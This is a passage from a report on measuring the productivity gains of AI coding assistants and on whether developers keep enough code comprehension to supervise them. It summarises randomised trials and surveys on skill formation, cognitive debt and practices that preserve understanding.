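A team that wants to detect a 10 per cent gain therefore needs about half a year, by which time it will probably be using a different model. Large gains are much easier to confirm. A team can test in a fortnight whether its developers are three times as fast. If they are, the time per task over 40 tasks should fall by about two thirds, with an interval from roughly half to three quarters.

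The main difficulty is persuading developers to work without the assistant. Random assignment can be weighted so that they do only one task in five without it, but this makes the confidence interval a quarter wider than an even split would for the same number of tasks. Choosing tasks from the team's existing list, before anyone knows they will be randomly assigned, also makes it harder for developers to hold back the tasks best suited to the assistant. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay for the same reason. It has also considered giving each person AI for all tasks or none, but this makes recruitment harder and the results less precise.

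If nobody is willing to work without AI, the team can still compare two tools or two ways of working, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. A coin flip might decide between a cheap model and an expensive one, or between one agent and three at a time. This won't measure the total gain from AI, but it is more useful to a team that has no intention of giving up its assistant.

Session records offer an easier check. In its note, METR counted each ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message, counting it only once even if several agents were running. A team can do the same and have a model estimate how long each task would have taken by hand, then ask developers to make their own estimates for a sample of the tasks. In METR's test on 34 such estimates, the model was usually within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold gain from no gain, but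 not a 10 per cent gain from a 30 per cent one.

None of these methods measures value unless the team also records what the work was for. Before each task, the person who requested it can note whether the team would have done it without AI. The hours saved on tasks marked "no" belong in a separate column, since the team would have spent no time on them without AI.

Many companies measure how much developers use AI instead of how much time it saves. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 60 per cent of developers said their use of AI counted as a sign of productivity, while only 42 per cent of leaders believed they were measuring the right things. Use is a poor measure of time saved, because a developer whose agent fails three times sends more prompts than one whose agent succeeds on the first try.

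## Keeping enough understanding to supervise

A developer who saves an hour with a coding assistant may lose part of it later, when someone has to check or repair code that nobody on the team wrote. The loss may grow over time. Checking code takes programming skill and knowledge of the codebase, which developers gain partly by writing code. Assistants reduce how much they write. If all of this is true, developers who rely on assistants gradually become less able to supervise them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation, where operators who rarely run a process by hand lose the skill they need when the machine fails.

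Developers who use AI assistants may fail to learn new skills, forget old ones, or lose their understanding of a particular codebase. Experiments show that assistants can reduce how much people learn and how well they know their own code. There is hardly any evidence on whether experienced developers lose their skills.

### Finding faults in generated code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short Java tasks. Each person solved one by hand and one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and unexpectedly asked participants to find them.

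| Code | Time to write it | Faults found | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | Not applicable | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People found more faults in code they knew, and they knew code better if they had written it by hand. The assistant saved ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute to the search for faults, but participants using it missed about 1.7 times as many. Each extra point on a five-point self-rating of programming ability was associated with 37 per cent less time per fault.

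Handwritten code had an advantage partly because it was fresh in participants' memory. They said they had remembered the original code for 59 per cent of the faults they found in handwritten code and 34 per cent of those they found in the assistant's code. The difference might be smaller after a few weeks, but it might be larger in a real project, since each task here involved a single function.

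For *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game and then answer questions about their own code. Half used a coding agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The agent users built a more accurate game in less time but scored much lower on the questions. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, although the agent users had started with better code.

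Working code is therefore weaker evidence of its author's understanding than it used to be. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application. Their code passed more tests when they used GitHub Copilot, but their understanding did not measurably improve. They had all worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the codebase a little when they started using Copilot.

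### Anthropic's trial on learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial run through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The 52 participants wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution.

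Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. Anthropic gives average scores of 50 per cent for the group that had used the assistant and 67 per cent for the group that had not. This gap of 17 percentage points is a quarter of the control group's score, so reports that AI users scored "17 per cent lower" understate it. However, the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging, which supervisors particularly need.

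The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The median participant with the assistant ran into one error, compared with three in the control group, which had no assistant. Shen and Tamkin think much of what the control group learned came from solving those errors.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped the assistant's users by how they had worked:

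| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
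| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, much the same as the control group. Participants chose how to work, and the curious ones may have been better programmers, so this does not prove that asking questions protects learning. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, so typing itself probably does not help people learn.

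Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, so their trial is good evidence that the assistant caused people to learn less about Trio in that session. One session cannot show whether the assistant's users would later catch up. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to study Trio than someone whose job depends on it. InfoQ (2026) reports the objection that the trial measures learning something new, not programming ability in general. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke similarly questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber".

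Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes the sample as mostly junior. The control group scored higher at every level of experience.

### What happens over months

There are still few longer studies, although the research that Mohamed and colleagues reviewed had already raised concerns about developers handing their thinking to the tools. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. The 95 who completed both questionnaires reported a modest shift towards checking work, which does not suggest growing carelessness, but the study recorded their impressions and did not test their skills. Awan's comparison of developers before and after they adopted agents found that coding effort stayed about the same, so the argument may be based on an overestimate of how much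 assistants reduce hands-on work.

When a developer approves a faulty change, it is hard to tell whether they lacked the skill to see the fault or relied on the assistant and didn't look. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) treats skills that fade through disuse separately from accepting output unchecked and from losing vigilance. Practice could help with fading skills, but a tired reviewer needs fewer changes to read.

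More reports describe developers losing track of their own codebase, a problem many now call "cognitive debt". *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other sources from early 2025 to September 2026. These sources describe a gap in understanding that goes unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, until somebody has to change or explain the code. The researchers selected sources that discuss the problem, so the review cannot show how common it is. Users in the Hedwig survey also often worried about this problem.

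### Whether other developers can maintain the code

Generated code might also be harder for everyone to understand, not only for the person who prompted it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, a study run in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to 75 other developers, who had to extend them without AI.

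Extending the AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either. Borg and colleagues had hoped for at least 128 people in the second group but got 75, so they could reliably detect only large effects. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

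All the developers in the second group were new to the code, so the experiment tested how easy the code was to maintain, not how well the people who wrote it understood it. Its result is compatible with those of Oertel and Balepur. AI-assisted code may be no harder for a newcomer to maintain, but its author understands it less well than if they had written it unaided. The participants mostly used suggestion tools, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent, so the result may not hold for the much larger changes that agents now make.

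### The case that developers will cope

Developers have long relied on code they don't fully understand, including libraries and passages copied from websites. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) cites older case studies in which no single developer understood a whole system. Because of compilers, most programmers now do good work without knowing how to write machine instructions. But a compiler follows exact rules and is rarely wrong, so programmers seldom have to check its output. An assistant has to interpret ambiguous requests, and its code, unlike a library, has no maintainers who can answer questions about it.

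Assistants can also help developers learn. Developers in Santos and colleagues' survey listed faster learning among the benefits, and participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial asked for explanations more often than for code (79 requests compared with 51). Reviewers have always had to check code that colleagues wrote. In Oertel's experiment, people understood code they had prompted better than code they had never seen.

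A developer may also learn less from each task but complete more tasks. Someone who learns three quarters as much from each task can make up the difference by finishing a third more of them. Shen and Tamkin's participants did not work fast enough to do this, but Oertel's finished 1.7 times as many tasks per hour with the assistant. The extra tasks only help if the developer learns something new from them, which is doubtful if the developer hands the difficult part to the assistant every time.

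Better agents may reduce the need for people to understand every line, because agents can both write and repair code. Some teams already work this way, according to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). One participant said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then reruns its existing tests. This works only for faults that the tests detect, so someone still has to know what the program should do.

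### Practices that preserve understanding

The most direct test of a remedy required people to explain generated code before they could use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, randomly assigned 78 novices to three equal groups and gave them 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. One group worked by hand and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third used the same model, but a second model blocked each large insertion until the participant had explained how the code worked. Everyone then had 30 minutes, without AI, to repair a fault that the researcher had planted in their code.

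| Group | Average building time | Score for the application | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 min | 65% | 18 of 26 |
| Free use of AI | 48 min | 92% | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 65 min | 89% | 16 of 26 |

Explaining the code added about a third to the building time, but people were still faster than those working by hand. The repair task may exaggerate the benefit, because participants had been prompted to explain how the code "handles state updates", meaning changes to the data the application keeps track of, and the planted fault was in that part. A fault elsewhere would have been a fairer test. Nearly three quarters of the group found the requirement annoying at first, so developers might switch it off if they could.

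The evidence for other practices is weaker, mostly because people chose them for themselves.

| Practice | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant for explanations | Went with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but the 6 agent users who did this in Balepur's study scored only 64% on questions about their code |
| Working out the technical steps before prompting | 74% in Balepur's study, compared with 65% for those who copied the task description |
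| Accepting changes file by file | 78% in Balepur's study, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically, though the careful reviewers also knew more beforehand |
| Going back to inspect code after writing it | Students with better understanding did this 4.7 times as often in Qiao's study |

No trial in this report tested writing a full design first. The closest practice is working out the technical steps. Oertel's results also suggest that this helps, since participants who copied the task description into the chat and kept most of the generated code took longer to find faults. Tavantzis and colleagues found that practitioners recommend small changes and written reasons for decisions, but their review did not test whether these preserve understanding. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) warns against confusing such practices with safeguards. A second reviewer may catch a fault,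 but that does not teach the author how the code works.

A tool's design can matter as much as the user's habits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved their practice results by 48 per cent but lowered their scores in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. For programmers, *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) adds a diagram of the project that developers can inspect and change while working with an agent. Oertel and colleagues report that in a study of 16 people, it shifted participants' understanding towards how the parts of a program fit together.

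*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) says that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom, so a team has to choose its practices on limited evidence. Explaining every change would take a lot of time, but the charity could require explanations for changes to payments and logins. Before merging the page for cancelling donations, the developer could explain what happens to a payment the bank is already processing. The reviewer could then point to a passage of code and ask what would change if it were removed, as Qiao's comprehension test did.

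The charity can also test whether it still understands its code well enough to supervise an assistant. Once or twice a year, a colleague could plant a fault in a private copy of the payment code and see whether anyone can find it within half an hour without an assistant. If nobody can, someone should write the next few payment changes by hand.
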